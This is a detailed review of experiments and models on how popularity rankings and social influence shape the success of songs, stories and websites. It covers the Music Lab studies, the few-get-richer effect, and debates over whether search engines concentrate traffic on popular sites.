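Inequality in downloads is weak evidence of lock-in, because good songs should get more than bad ones. The stronger evidence is that the same song does well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For a song with 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference is four percentage points.

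Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody. To measure this difference, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and compared the halves in the same way as the worlds. In both versions of the experiment, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Ranking the songs by downloads raised unpredictability by about 50%, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

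The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaged over the eight worlds, the songs finished in nearly the same order in both versions, with a correlation of 0.93. So ranking by downloads favoured the same kinds of song, but it made each song's success depend more on what happened early in its own world.

The ranked worlds had different winning songs after about 700 people had taken part in each, which shows that early accidents matter but not that their effects are permanent. Each world produced only about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule that often identified the eventual winner early. Such a rule would work if early leads became locked in, but also if some songs took the lead early because they were better.

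Salganik and Watts later repeated the ranked version with 2,930 older and more international participants, split between two worlds and an independent group. Inequality in the two worlds was about the same as before, but unpredictability seemed lower. Participants in these worlds averaged 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier ranked worlds, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. Their explanation fits the models in which the best items win more reliably when users compare more of them.

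### Separating position from visible popularity

In the ranked worlds, position bias and copying both favoured the most downloaded song. Salganik and colleagues never ranked the songs by downloads while hiding the counts, so the ranked worlds alone do not separate the two effects. Comparing the two versions of the experiment does not fully separate them either, because the layout also changed from a grid to a column and the participants differed. Women and girls made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second.

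*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they then downloaded them. In the randomly ordered Expedia lists, position likewise affected clicks but had no detectable effect on bookings after a click.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, hid vote counts to isolate the effect of position. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to vote for interesting items in a list of 100 science stories. Some participants saw the stories in random order, which gave a measure of each story's appeal. Others saw them ranked by votes so far, in two parallel groups whose votes were counted separately. A third arrangement,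 the activity order, moved a story to the top whenever someone voted for it.

A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower in the list, while the most appealing story was only about four times as appealing as the least appealing one. By the lock-in rule, even the least appealing story could have stayed in first place if the most appealing one was in the middle of the list.

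The ranking by votes almost stopped changing after about 50 people. Votes were equally concentrated in the two worlds, but on different stories. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, the votes in one world had no detectable relation to the votes in the other. Position bias can therefore make success unpredictable even when nobody sees what others chose.

The resulting orders were still much better than chance. For most participants who saw the stories ranked by votes, at least 40% of the first 20 stories came from the most appealing fifth, compared with about 20% in a random order. The activity order measured appeal more accurately and repeatably, but it put fewer of the best stories near the top.

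In a follow-up, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) showed 813 people the same kind of list with vote counts. Some saw it in the activity order and others in a fixed order. The researchers used the earlier votes to predict how many votes each story would get from its appeal and position alone, then compared the predictions with the actual votes. Relative to the predictions, stories with vote counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratios were about 4 for position and 3 for appeal.

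Position was therefore the stronger influence, though the figure for counts is based on few cases, since only 165 of about 81,000 showings had a count in the top quarter of the range. Hogg and Lerman also did not show counts in a list ranked by votes, where the story with the highest count also has the best position.

Counts affected voting as well as attention in this experiment. Among people who opened a story, the chance of voting for it was 50% without counts and 66% with them, which seems to contradict the finding of Krumme and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since Music Lab participants chose songs for themselves, while these participants recommended stories to others and may have cared more about what others thought important.

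In another experiment, *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also found that ranking increased unpredictability more than visible popularity did, according to the summary by Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*. Epstein's group varied the layout as well as the popularity counts in their own study.

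Epstein and colleagues invited people to vote for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. They assigned 549 voters to 16 worlds, which differed in layout and in whether popularity was visible, with four worlds for each combination. One layout was a list ranked by votes, and the other was a "cloud" that showed all the animals at once. Where popularity was visible, each picture showed its vote count and grew as it gained votes.

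Showing popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.62 in the ranked lists without counts to about 0.70. It also raised the average difference in an animal's share of votes between two worlds from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Copying can therefore make outcomes more unequal and less predictable even when the list is ranked by popularity. However, popular animals also had larger pictures, which may have attracted votes regardless of the counts. Both list conditions were ranked by votes, so the experiment does not measure the effect of ranking itself.

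Votes were spread less evenly in the cloud than in the list, with a Gini coefficient about 0.07 higher, although one of the other measures of inequality showed no significant difference. Replacing a list with another layout therefore does not always help, although it seemed to in Kammerer and Gerjets's grid of medical search results.

The sample was small because Covid-19 reduced publicity for the project. Epstein and colleagues had planned for 1,000 voters but got about 34 per world. They also changed their analysis of unpredictability after registering their plan, partly because most votes went to animals that participants had added during the experiment.

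In most worlds, participants came to favour animals with a head, eyes and a nose. In several worlds with visible popularity, they instead favoured underwater creatures with none of these features. Epstein and colleagues regard such variety as a benefit where people's tastes differ, but not where answers can be right or wrong.

### Questions with a correct answer

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people questions such as how many dots a picture contained. One group of about 600 people wrote down their own guesses. Two other groups of similar size chose the better of two answers, shown in random order. With no label, people chose the top answer 52% of the time. When the researchers falsely labelled it the most popular, the figure rose to 59%.

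In the model that Burghardt and colleagues fitted to these choices, some people pick at random and some pick the top answer whatever it is. Everyone else picks the answer closer to their own guess. Let p be the share who pick the top answer regardless, leaving aside those who pick at random. The better answer gets more votes from second place than the worse one gets from first only if:

share of independent judges who prefer the better answer > 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

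Without the label, p was 0.05, so the better answer needs the support of about 53% of independent judges to overtake reliably. A worse answer can therefore stay on top with 47% support, which means it must be about 90% as good as its rival under the lock-in rule. With the label, p was 0.21 and the better answer needs about 63%, so a worse answer can stay on top with 37% support and need only be 58% as good.

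Burghardt and colleagues then simulated the feedback loop with values close to those for labelled answers. When the two answers were similar in quality and the worse one started with a few extra votes, it usually still ranked first after 20,000 votes. The experiment measured real people's individual choices but did not test the feedback loop on them. It also offered only two answers, both easy to see, so position bias was probably much weaker than in a list that people have to scroll through.

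D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues ran a feedback loop with real participants and news articles. Real publishers might also change what they write in response to a ranking, but *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) points out that researchers have done far fewer experiments on feedback that involves producers as well as consumers.

### How long a false lead lasts

For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts gave bad songs a lead. They ran the ranked version of Music Lab for a while in two worlds and then inverted the popularity order. The most and least downloaded songs swapped positions and download counts, as did the second and second-last, and so on. The study had 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs tended to recover. Epstein and colleagues note that the inversion also led to fewer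 downloads overall.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the inversion had favoured the worse song. In every pair, the better song's share of the pair's downloads grew after the inversion. Among the later half of participants, the song that had moved from first place to last got 99 downloads in one world, against 58 for the song that had replaced it, and 75 against 74 in the other. The second result is closer to a tie than a recovery, and it came only after many people had seen the false order.

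A good source may also recover more easily from the very bottom of a long list than from the middle. Lerman and Hogg found that stories at the end of their list got somewhat more votes than those just above, and they report that Salganik and colleagues had seen the same in Music Lab.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave more than 100,000 online comments one false positive vote, one false negative vote or neither. Other users offset the negative votes, but the positive ones raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*.

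Van de Rijt also looked for recovery in the original Music Lab experiments, where early leads were accidental. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and calculated how strongly each half correlated with the songs' quality. The table shows these correlations averaged over the eight worlds. The last row shows the correlation for similarly sized samples from the later half of the independent group's downloads.

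| Downloads | Random order, counts shown | Ranked by downloads, counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier half | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Later half | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Independent choices | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds, and van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. That is true of the worlds with a random order, but the correction in the ranked worlds was further from complete. The match got worse in one ranked world, where a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in all seven other ranked worlds. This may be lock-in, although van de Rijt points out that it could also be chance.

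Van de Rijt argues more broadly that a worse option locks in only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose only 15% of people would choose it independently, but 95% of early users happen to choose it. If 55% of the next users choose it, its overall share falls, which weakens its influence on the users after them. Its share keeps falling until the better option takes the lead. In a new experiment with seven choices between two options, he gave the worse option a false lead and continued until people's choices settled, and the better option won every time.

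This argument works when people see how popular each option is and can easily consider both. A search results page usually shows the order but not the counts, so a shrinking lead looks the same to users as a large one. In van de Rijt's example, the worse option would keep getting 55% of new choices as long as it ranked first. Its overall share would fall from 95% towards 55%, so it would stay on top.

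## Why a few sources on one side can draw more traffic than many

Different sources often give the same answer. Of 20 pages on vaccine safety, 17 might say that the vaccines are safe and three that they are dangerous, and a reader who wants one of these answers may not mind which page gives it. If the search engine ranks pages by clicks, the side with fewer pages has an advantage. Under this "few-get-richer" effect, a class of sources can draw more total clicks when it has fewer members.

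Suppose that 40 of every 100 users want a warning, 40 want reassurance and 20 have no preference. Only three pages carry the warning, so each gets about 13 clicks from the users who want it, while the 17 reassuring pages get two or three each from the users who want reassurance. The three warnings therefore rise to the top, where users with no preference are most likely to click them. If each place gets 1.22 times the clicks of the place below, about 83% of the users with no preference choose a warning, and the three pages get 57% of all clicks. If 17 pages carried the warning and three the reassurance, the reassuring pages would rise instead, and the 17 warnings together would get only 43%.

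An accidental early lead makes a ranking less predictable but can favour either side. Germano and colleagues point out that the few-get-richer effect, by contrast, consistently favours the side with fewer sources. They prove that it occurs in the long run when most users have no preference between the sides. In their simulations it also appeared when only a fifth of users had no preference, and even when supporters of one side outnumbered supporters of the other by seven to one. The effect grew stronger as the share of users without a preference increased.

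### One dissenting site among twenty

Germano and Sobbrio had already found this effect in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* and called it the "advantage of the fewer". In their model, every website gives one of two answers to a question such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each user has a hunch about the answer, which is right with probability p, and an impression of which answer most websites give, which is right with probability mu.

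If the user's hunch matches what she thinks is the majority's answer, she clicks only sites that give that answer. If the two conflict, the answer that matches her hunch has an appeal of gamma, and the other has an appeal of 1 − gamma. The model divides each answer's appeal equally among the sites that give it, then multiplies each site's share by the site's weight in the ranking.

In an example with 20 sites, one gives the wrong answer. Let p be 0.55, gamma 0.33 and mu 1, which means everyone knows which answer most sites give. The 55% of users with the right hunch never click the dissenting site. The other 45% have a hunch that conflicts with the majority answer, and when the sites are listed in random order, they choose the dissenting site 33% of the time. It therefore gets 0.45 × 0.33, or about 15%, of all clicks.

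With a popularity ranking, every site starts with a weight of 5%. The dissenting site gets 15% of the early clicks, while each of the other 19 gets about 4.5%, so the engine moves it up. Torn users then choose it more often, which moves it up further. The growth stops when the site's share of clicks equals its weight in the ranking. If s is that share, then:

s = 0.45 × 0.33s ÷ [0.33s + 0.67 × (1 − s) ÷ 19]

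The fraction after 0.45 is the chance that a torn user picks the dissenting site. Dividing both sides by s and rearranging gives:

0.33s + 0.0353 × (1 − s) = 0.1485

The solution is s = 0.38, so the dissenting site ends up with 38% of clicks, and torn users choose it 85% of the time instead of 33%.

The table shows what the model's equations give for larger groups of dissenting sites. In the last two columns, mu is 0.9, so one user in ten is wrong about which answer most sites give.

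| Dissenting sites out of 20 | Random order, mu = 1 | Popularity ranking, mu = 1 | Random order, mu = 0.9 | Popularity ranking, mu = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 38% | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% | 22% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 14% | 22% | 32% |
| 4 | 15% | 0% | 22% | 24% |

Four dissenting sites share 15% of early clicks, so each gets fewer than a typical mainstream site and drops in the ranking. When mu is 1, their traffic falls to zero because every user who clicks them is torn and can switch sides. When mu is 0.9, some users believe the dissenting answer and also think that most sites give it. These users look for dissenting sites wherever they rank, so the sites' total traffic falls more gradually.

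The effect requires users who weigh an answer against its rank. It disappears if gamma is 0 or 1, because each user then considers only one answer. It occurs for any value of the exponent alpha at which users respond to rank. A lone dissenting site also needs enough initial support to rise above its starting weight of 5%. When mu is 1, this requires gamma to exceed 0.11.

Correcting clicks for position bias would only partly solve the problem. When results are shown in a random order, the lone site still gets 15% of clicks, compared with 4.5% for any other single site. An engine that set its weights by these unbiased shares would still rank the lone site first, and in this example the site would get about 28% of clicks.

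The effect favours claims with few sources, whether or not they are true. Germano and Sobbrio suggest that it helps misinformation spread because dubious claims usually appear on few websites. But if the lone site were right and the other 19 wrong, its share of traffic would still rise from 18% in a random order to about 50%.

### When popularity ranking helps people find the truth

In the same model, ranking by popularity can also lead people to correct answers. If 14 of the 20 sites are correct and mu is 1, popularity ranking eventually sends every user to a correct site, compared with 85% of users when the sites are in random order. People with good hunches click correct sites, which moves those sites up the ranking for people whose hunches are wrong.

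If 18 sites are correct, however, popularity ranking sends only 71% of users to one of them, compared with 85% in a random order. The two wrong sites gain traffic because there are so few of them. Making websites more accurate can therefore leave users worse informed, but making users' own hunches more accurate always helps.

Germano and Sobbrio prove that popularity ranking does better than a random order when users reliably know the majority's answer and give little weight to their own hunches. If users give more weight to their hunches, popularity ranking still does better as long as the websites are not too accurate. Germano and Sobbrio count a click on a correct site as learning, so they assume that people believe what they read there.

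The version published in 2020 gives the positive result more prominence. The 2018 abstract begins with the advantage of the fewer, which it presents as a result that "explains the diffusion of misinformation". The 2020 abstract begins with how popularity ranking passes on information between users, and presents the advantage of the fewer only as something that "can potentially explain" misinformation. The weaker wording fits the model better because the outcome depends on how many sites are wrong and how users choose.

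### An experiment with cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues tested the effect with pictures. They recruited 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 30% said they were cat people, 55% dog people and 15% neither. Participants then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, each opening a picture of a cat or a dog. They could see only three or four buttons without scrolling. Each participant clicked one button and rated the picture.

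The researchers varied the number of dog pictures and always started with the cats on top. In four conditions, each click could change the order for the next person, while in four matching conditions the order never changed. Each condition had about 100 participants.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, ranked by clicks | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Simulated share, ranked by clicks |
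|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% | 60% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% | 75% |

Three dog pictures drew more clicks than 17 when clicks determined the order, even though the three started in the last three places. In the fixed order, the three stayed there and drew fewer clicks than the 17. The last column comes from simulations in which every condition had the same mix of cat people, dog people and others.

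The researchers estimated that a picture got 1.22 times as many clicks as it would have got one place lower. At that rate, a picture would get about six times as many clicks in first place as in tenth. They also estimated that, without position bias, dog people would choose a dog 92% of the time, but cat people would choose a cat only 74% of the time. Many cat people were therefore open to either animal, which may explain how the effect could appear even though few participants had no preference.

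These estimates imply that dogs would have received about 66% of clicks without position bias, however many dog pictures there were. The three dogs received 71%, a gain of about five points, while the 17 dogs received 53%, a loss of about 13. Most of the gap therefore came from the condition in which three cats stayed ahead of 17 dogs. Those cats had started in the top three places, so their early lead may have helped them as much as their small number did. The three dogs are better evidence for the effect because they had to overcome the worst starting places.

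Each condition was run only once, whereas Music Lab ran eight parallel worlds. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap runs from about 5 to 31 points, but it treats the clicks as independent. Each click could change what later participants saw, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Eight dog pictures also drew more clicks than three, so clicks did not fall steadily as the number of dogs rose. Germano and colleagues attribute this to an uneven mix of participants. They asked about preferences only after assigning people to conditions, and dog people made up 65% of the group that saw eight dogs but 55% of the group that saw three. This imbalance can explain only part of the reversal, and the rest may be chance. When the researchers simulated the experiment with the actual numbers of dog people, three dogs still drew slightly more clicks than eight, 76% compared with 73%. The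 main comparison, between three dogs and 17, does not have this problem because dog people made up 55% of both groups.

The simulations provide limited support for the model because the researchers simulated the same eight conditions they had used to estimate its parameters. A stronger test would be to predict the results of a new experiment.

### Choosing a side before a source

Both models assume that people choose a side and then a source on that side. Under this assumption, a side's appeal does not depend on how many sources it has, and its sources share that appeal equally. The few-get-richer effect depends heavily on the assumption.

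If users judged every site separately, a torn user in Germano and Sobbrio's example would find the dissenting site about half as appealing as each of the other 19. The lone site would then lose its traffic instead of gaining more. If the 20 undecided users in the 100-user example cared only about a page's rank, not its side, the three warnings would get 49% of clicks and the 17 warnings 51%, so the effect would disappear. The effect would return only if each rank got more than about 1.26 times the clicks of the rank below.

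The picture experiment suited the assumption well because people saw a picture only after clicking its button, so they had little reason apart from position to prefer one dog to another. The model matched the share of clicks on dogs in all four fixed orders to within three percentage points.

News articles differ in more ways, and a reader may choose an interesting headline regardless of its politics. In a news headline experiment by D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, political stance significantly improved predictions of people's choices overall, but not for articles about immigration. People do not always choose a side first, even when each article has a political label.

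### Later experiments with news

Several of the same researchers later replaced the pictures with news. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues first showed 432 people ten articles in random order and estimated the ratio between neighbouring places at only 1.09. At that ratio, the three warnings in the opening example would get 54% of clicks and the 17 warnings 46%, a much smaller gap than with pictures.

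They then ran 24 lists whose order depended on the choices of 1,534 participants. Half of the lists ranked articles by clicks alone, with three separate lists for each of four political topics. In these lists, centrist articles rose to an average rank of 2.4. Moderate articles averaged 4.7 on the left and 6.7 on the right, and more extreme articles averaged 6.0 on the left and 7.7 on the right.

This might be a few-get-richer effect. Participants saw only the labels left, centre and right. Each list had four left, four right and two centre articles, so readers who wanted centrist news had fewer to choose from. But the centrist articles may also have been acceptable to more people. The researchers never varied the number of articles in each category, so the experiment does not test whether having fewer sources attracts more traffic. It is still good evidence that a click-based ranking does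 not always favour extreme sources.

In the other 12 lists, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, and a like or share counted the same as 100 extra clicks. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more of the most extreme articles on their own side than in the lists ranked by clicks alone. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) likewise finds, in a theoretical model, that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. Extreme or misleading sources can therefore gain from how a platform counts engagement, even if there are many of them.

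Visible like counts might strengthen the few-get-richer effect, because a lone source that attracts a whole group's clicks may also show the highest count. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues found in an experiment that a high like count attracted clicks at least as strongly as a high position, but they did not test a ranking in which clicks raised both an article's count and its rank.

### Could banning some misleading sites help the others?

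Germano and colleagues warn that removing some "alternative" news sources could increase the total traffic to those that remain. Germano and Sobbrio's equations show how this might happen. Suppose that 17 accurate sites compete with three misleading ones, and that p, gamma and mu are 0.55, 0.33 and 1 as before. The three misleading sites together get 14% of clicks. If a regulator removes one, the other two together get 28%, and if it removes two, the last one gets 38%. When mu is 0.9, removing two raises the misleading share from 32% to 45%.

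This calculation assumes that a ban does not change what people believe or want to read. Some readers of a banned site might stop reading about the topic, and others might hear less of the claim and stop believing it. When mu is 1, removing two sites would leave total misleading traffic unchanged if it also cut the share of users with the wrong hunch from 45% to about 25%. So the warning depends on how strongly people's beliefs respond to the ban, and neither model includes that response.

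The models are also implausible when a banned site has few readers. In the models, sites on the same side split that side's appeal equally, so removing one of two misleading sites doubles the appeal of the other, even if nobody was reading the banned site. In reality, removing an unread site should change almost nothing. Because the models treat all sites on one side as equally appealing, they also cannot show what happens when a regulator bans the most attractive one.

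The picture experiment offers little direct evidence about bans. Nobody removed a picture after people had started clicking, and the conditions with fewer dogs had more cats, whereas a ban shortens the list. The closest comparison to a partial ban is between eight dogs and three, where the dogs' share fell from 76% to 71%. Germano and Sobbrio simulated lists of different lengths by varying the number of correct sites while keeping ten incorrect ones, and the side with fewer sites kept its advantage. This answers the objection about list length, but not the one about readers' reactions.

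A lone misleading site with a lot of traffic would also tempt others to copy it, and the new sites could weaken its advantage. Germano and Sobbrio argue that new sites may have only a limited effect, partly because mainstream publishers may not want to risk their reputations by repeating a dubious claim. But many misleading sites have no reputation to lose, and a banned publisher could return under another name.

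The same equations imply that adding accurate pages could also backfire. With mu at 1, if the number of accurate sites rose from 17 to 30 and the number of misleading sites stayed at three, the misleading sites' share of traffic would rise from 14% to 31%. This would happen only if people who wanted the accurate answer spread their clicks evenly over all 30 sites. But many would probably go to a familiar health agency, whose page could then stay at the top however many other sites gave the same answer.

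## Links and traffic across the web: did search engines favour popular sites?

The few-get-richer effect works within a single list of results. In the early 2000s, researchers worried more broadly that search engines were sending people to the same popular sites whatever they searched for. Critics called this "Googlearchy", a word from the title of a 2003 paper on political websites by Matthew Hindman and two colleagues. Hindman found that the vast majority of websites link to only a handful of sites, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Does the Web Democratize Politics?* His later book covered nearly three million web pages and described how Google and Yahoo funnelled traffic to popular outlets, according to Goldsmith Awards' *The Myth of Digital Democracy*.

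Much of the dispute was about how steeply a page's traffic rises with the number of links to it. Traffic should rise roughly in proportion to links if people find pages only by following links, and faster if search engines add to the advantage of popular pages.

### Where new links went

Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained about 8 million new links, more than 70% of the total, while the 60% with the fewest gained almost none.

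However, pages in the next 20% gained links at a faster percentage rate than pages in the top 20%. The top group's lead over them therefore shrank as a ratio, even though it grew in absolute terms. The stricter definition of "rich-get-richer" requires the ratio to rise, and only the lead of these two groups over the bottom 60% meets it.

Search engines need not have caused any of this. A new page usually has a menu that links to its site's home page, so an already well-linked page gains a link without anyone searching for it. Cho and Roy do not describe removing such links. Writers also copy links from other pages, and good pages may keep attracting links because they are good. Earlier models of the web's growth produced a few heavily linked pages without including a search engine.

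Cho and Roy recognised that their crawl could not isolate the effect of search engines, because nobody could run an experiment in which people stopped using them. They instead used a mathematical model to compare how the web would grow with and without search engines.

### The predicted 66-fold delay

The model compares two imaginary webs. In the first, people find pages only by following links at random, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, defined as the share of all web users who like it. In the second, people find pages only through one search engine, which always shows the same pages in order of popularity.

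To work out the visits in the second web, Cho and Roy combined two patterns from real data. Records from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks fall with rank to the power 3/2, so the first result gets 2.8 times as many clicks as the second and 32 times as many as the tenth. In a crawl of about 100 million pages, a page's rank number fell with its PageRank, also to the power 3/2. A page with four times the PageRank of another would therefore rank 100th instead of 800th. Treating PageRank as popularity and putting the two together gives:

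visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) ∝ (popularity^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = popularity^(9/4)

If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets nine times as many visits as the second in a web without search engines and 140 times as many in a web with them.

The model also assumes that each visit is equally likely to come from any user and that a fixed share of the people who discover a page like it. Cho and Roy modelled a page that nearly everyone would like but that only one user in 100 million liked at the start. With the same total number of visits in both webs, the page took about 25 units of time to become popular without search and 1,650 with it, 66 times as long.

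That figure depends heavily on how obscure the page is at the start. The table shows what the same equations give for pages with more initial fans.

| Users who like the page at the start | Time to become popular by links alone | Time to become popular by search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 25 | 1,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 | 93 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 5 |

If the page starts with ten times as many fans, it takes about four times as long to become popular with search as without it, but with a hundred times as many, it becomes popular faster with search. Real sites may well start with that many. When Cho and Roy fitted their links-only model to Google's growth from 1998, they had to assume that one user in 200,000 liked Google at the start, perhaps because many pages at Stanford University linked to it.

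The model predicts that a better page eventually overtakes a worse one, though after a long delay, because each page's popularity rises to the share of users who would like it. This popularity rises very suddenly once enough people have noticed the page, so Cho and Roy suggested promoting good new pages for a short time.

The click pattern probably exaggerates the effect of rank too, because AltaVista's records don't separate the effect of position from that of relevance. In the randomised or nearly random lists with reported figures, the first item got only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many clicks or views as the second, but none of these lists came from a general web search engine.

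A permanent advantage does appear in the model in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze, Vera and Chakrabarti, 2006). Web authors add new pages one at a time and choose which existing pages to link to. For each link, the author picks with probability p from a search engine's short list of the most-linked pages, called celebrities in the paper, and otherwise from the whole web. In both cases, pages with more links are more likely to be picked.

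The celebrity list soon becomes practically fixed. If authors use the list for a fraction p of their links, the pages on it keep a share of p ÷ (1 + p) of the total, counting both ends of every link, however large the web grows. For example, if authors use the list for half of their links, the share is a third. Without a search engine, the share of any such short list would shrink towards zero. But the model does not include differences in page quality, so it cannot show how much worse a celebrity could be than a page that never gets on the list.

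### Traffic to 28,164 pages

Both models assume that everyone sends the same query. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested the prediction against real traffic, which came from queries of every kind. They took link counts from Yahoo and traffic figures from Alexa, a company that recorded the pages viewed by users of its browser toolbar. They selected 26,124 of their 28,164 pages at random and took the rest from the busiest sites.

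They also repeated both steps of the derivation with their own data. Clicks fell with rank to the power 1.6, much as before, but rank fell with PageRank only to the power 1.1. Multiplying the two exponents predicts that clicks grow with PageRank to the power of about 1.8, instead of 2.25. Since a page's PageRank is roughly proportional to its number of links, this prediction can be compared directly with the measured relation between links and traffic.

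| Relation between links and traffic | Exponent | Traffic of a page with 100 times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| Search model, original estimates | 2.25 | About 32,000 times as much |
| Search model, new estimates | 1.8 | About 4,000 times as much |
| People follow links at random | 1 | 100 times as much |
| Measured | About 0.8 | About 40 times as much |

Traffic therefore rose more slowly with links than either theory predicted. The exponent of 0.8 describes only part of the data, because traffic levelled off among the most-linked sites.

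Fortunato and colleagues explained the result by the variety of queries. Suppose that each query matches one page in a thousand, chosen at random. When the 500th most popular page on the web matches a query, it has a 61% chance of ranking first, which happens if none of the 499 more popular pages match. In this model, the thousand most popular pages get about the same traffic, because few of them match the same query.

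Real queries differ in how many pages they match, so the researchers measured the number of matches for 200,000 queries and used the results to simulate 4.5 million searches. The simulated traffic closely matched the real traffic across a ten-thousandfold range in the number of links. This supports the explanation well because the model uses so little information about what people search for.

Other explanations are possible. Fortunato and colleagues suggest that good search engines might give people less reason to link to sites that are already easy to find. Popular sites would then have fewer links relative to their traffic, which would also affect the measured curve. The toolbar data included visits from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches, and toolbar users may not have been typical. Alexa also reported traffic for whole sites, whereas the link counts were for each site's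 main page.

Fortunato and colleagues made a stronger claim in their preprint than in the published paper. In the preprint, they wrote that search engines have an "egalitarian effect" and send more traffic to less popular sites than random surfing would. The published title refers only to the "mitigation" of bias. The weaker claim is safer because the comparison with a web without search still depends on a model, as it did for Cho and Roy.

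### What a comparison of sites can miss

The toolbar data compare different sites over the same three months, so they cannot show whether any site's lead grew or shrank. If sites gained new links in proportion to their traffic, an exponent of 0.8 would make the ratio of a leading site's links to a smaller site's fall over time. The same happens in Germano and Sobbrio's model when users respond weakly to rank. But Fortunato and colleagues did not observe the whole feedback loop, because they did not measure which sites gained links, and neither did Cho and Roy, who measured new links but not traffic.

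Traffic can also look evenly spread across the web while individual rankings are locked in. Suppose a thousand medical queries each have a different top site, which is worse than the site below it but stays first because of its past clicks. Visits would be spread over a thousand sites, and a plot of links against traffic might look egalitarian, even though every user would see a worse site above a better one.

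The variety of queries limits one kind of harm, because a site that ranks first for one query by accident does not automatically rank first for others. It does little to help someone who asks a common question that thousands of pages address. The assumption of a single fixed list is more realistic for a query like the one about Covid-19 vaccines than for the web as a whole.

### Traffic a decade later

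Some of the same researchers returned to the question with much more data in *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018). They analysed nearly 2.4 billion clicks by users of Yahoo's toolbar between July 2014 and March 2015. Traffic to a site rose in proportion to its PageRank, with an exponent of 1. Popular sites seemed to have a larger advantage than in 2006, but still a smaller one than the search model predicts, in which traffic rises faster than PageRank.

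Nikolov and colleagues suggest that social media or browsing on phones may explain the change. Differences in method may also explain some of it. The earlier study compared all of a site's traffic with the links to its main page, whereas this one used PageRank and counted only clicks from selected email services, social networks, search engines, Google News and Wikipedia.

For each service, they also measured how strongly each user's clicks favoured sites with a high PageRank. Search engines had the lowest popularity bias and email the highest, with social media, Google News and Wikipedia in between. This is evidence against the idea that search concentrates attention on popular sites more than other services do. It does not show that search leads people to less popular sites than they would otherwise visit, because people use search engines and email for different purposes.

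Popularity bias was much higher for clicks to news sites across all services, and differed little between them. This is possibly because many people search for the same few events at the same time, so the variety of queries may protect small outlets less.

Search engines provided nearly 23% of traffic to the news sites tracked by the analytics firm Parse.ly at the end of April 2019, according to CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019). The article covered an audit of Google's "Top Stories" box. Diakopoulos, one of the audit's authors, made a "very rough estimate" that the box raised CNN's traffic from Google by 24% and NPR's by 3.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is How Google Shapes People's Attention to the News* (2019). The audit did not address why some outlets dominated.

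*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that news results in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured well-known outlets, and national outlets over local ones. It measured how well known each outlet was using a link-based score similar to PageRank. The paper notes that Google strongly influences news sites' traffic, so ranking by popularity could widen existing inequalities. Because it compared outlets at only one time, it cannot show that such a self-reinforcing loop occurred.

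### Sources shown in 2025 and 2026

Popular sites still supply a large share of Google's ordinary results. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of queries in December 2025 and compared the results with a public ranking of the most popular websites. The top 1,000 sites accounted for 37.8% of all first-page results and 52.7% of results in first place, the position that brings the most clicks.

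Audits disagree about whether AI-generated answers rely on popular sites more or less than ordinary search results do. Grossman and colleagues found that 40.0% of the sources listed first in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its results, came from the top 1,000 sites, compared with 52.7% for ordinary results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that most AI search engines cite less popular sites.

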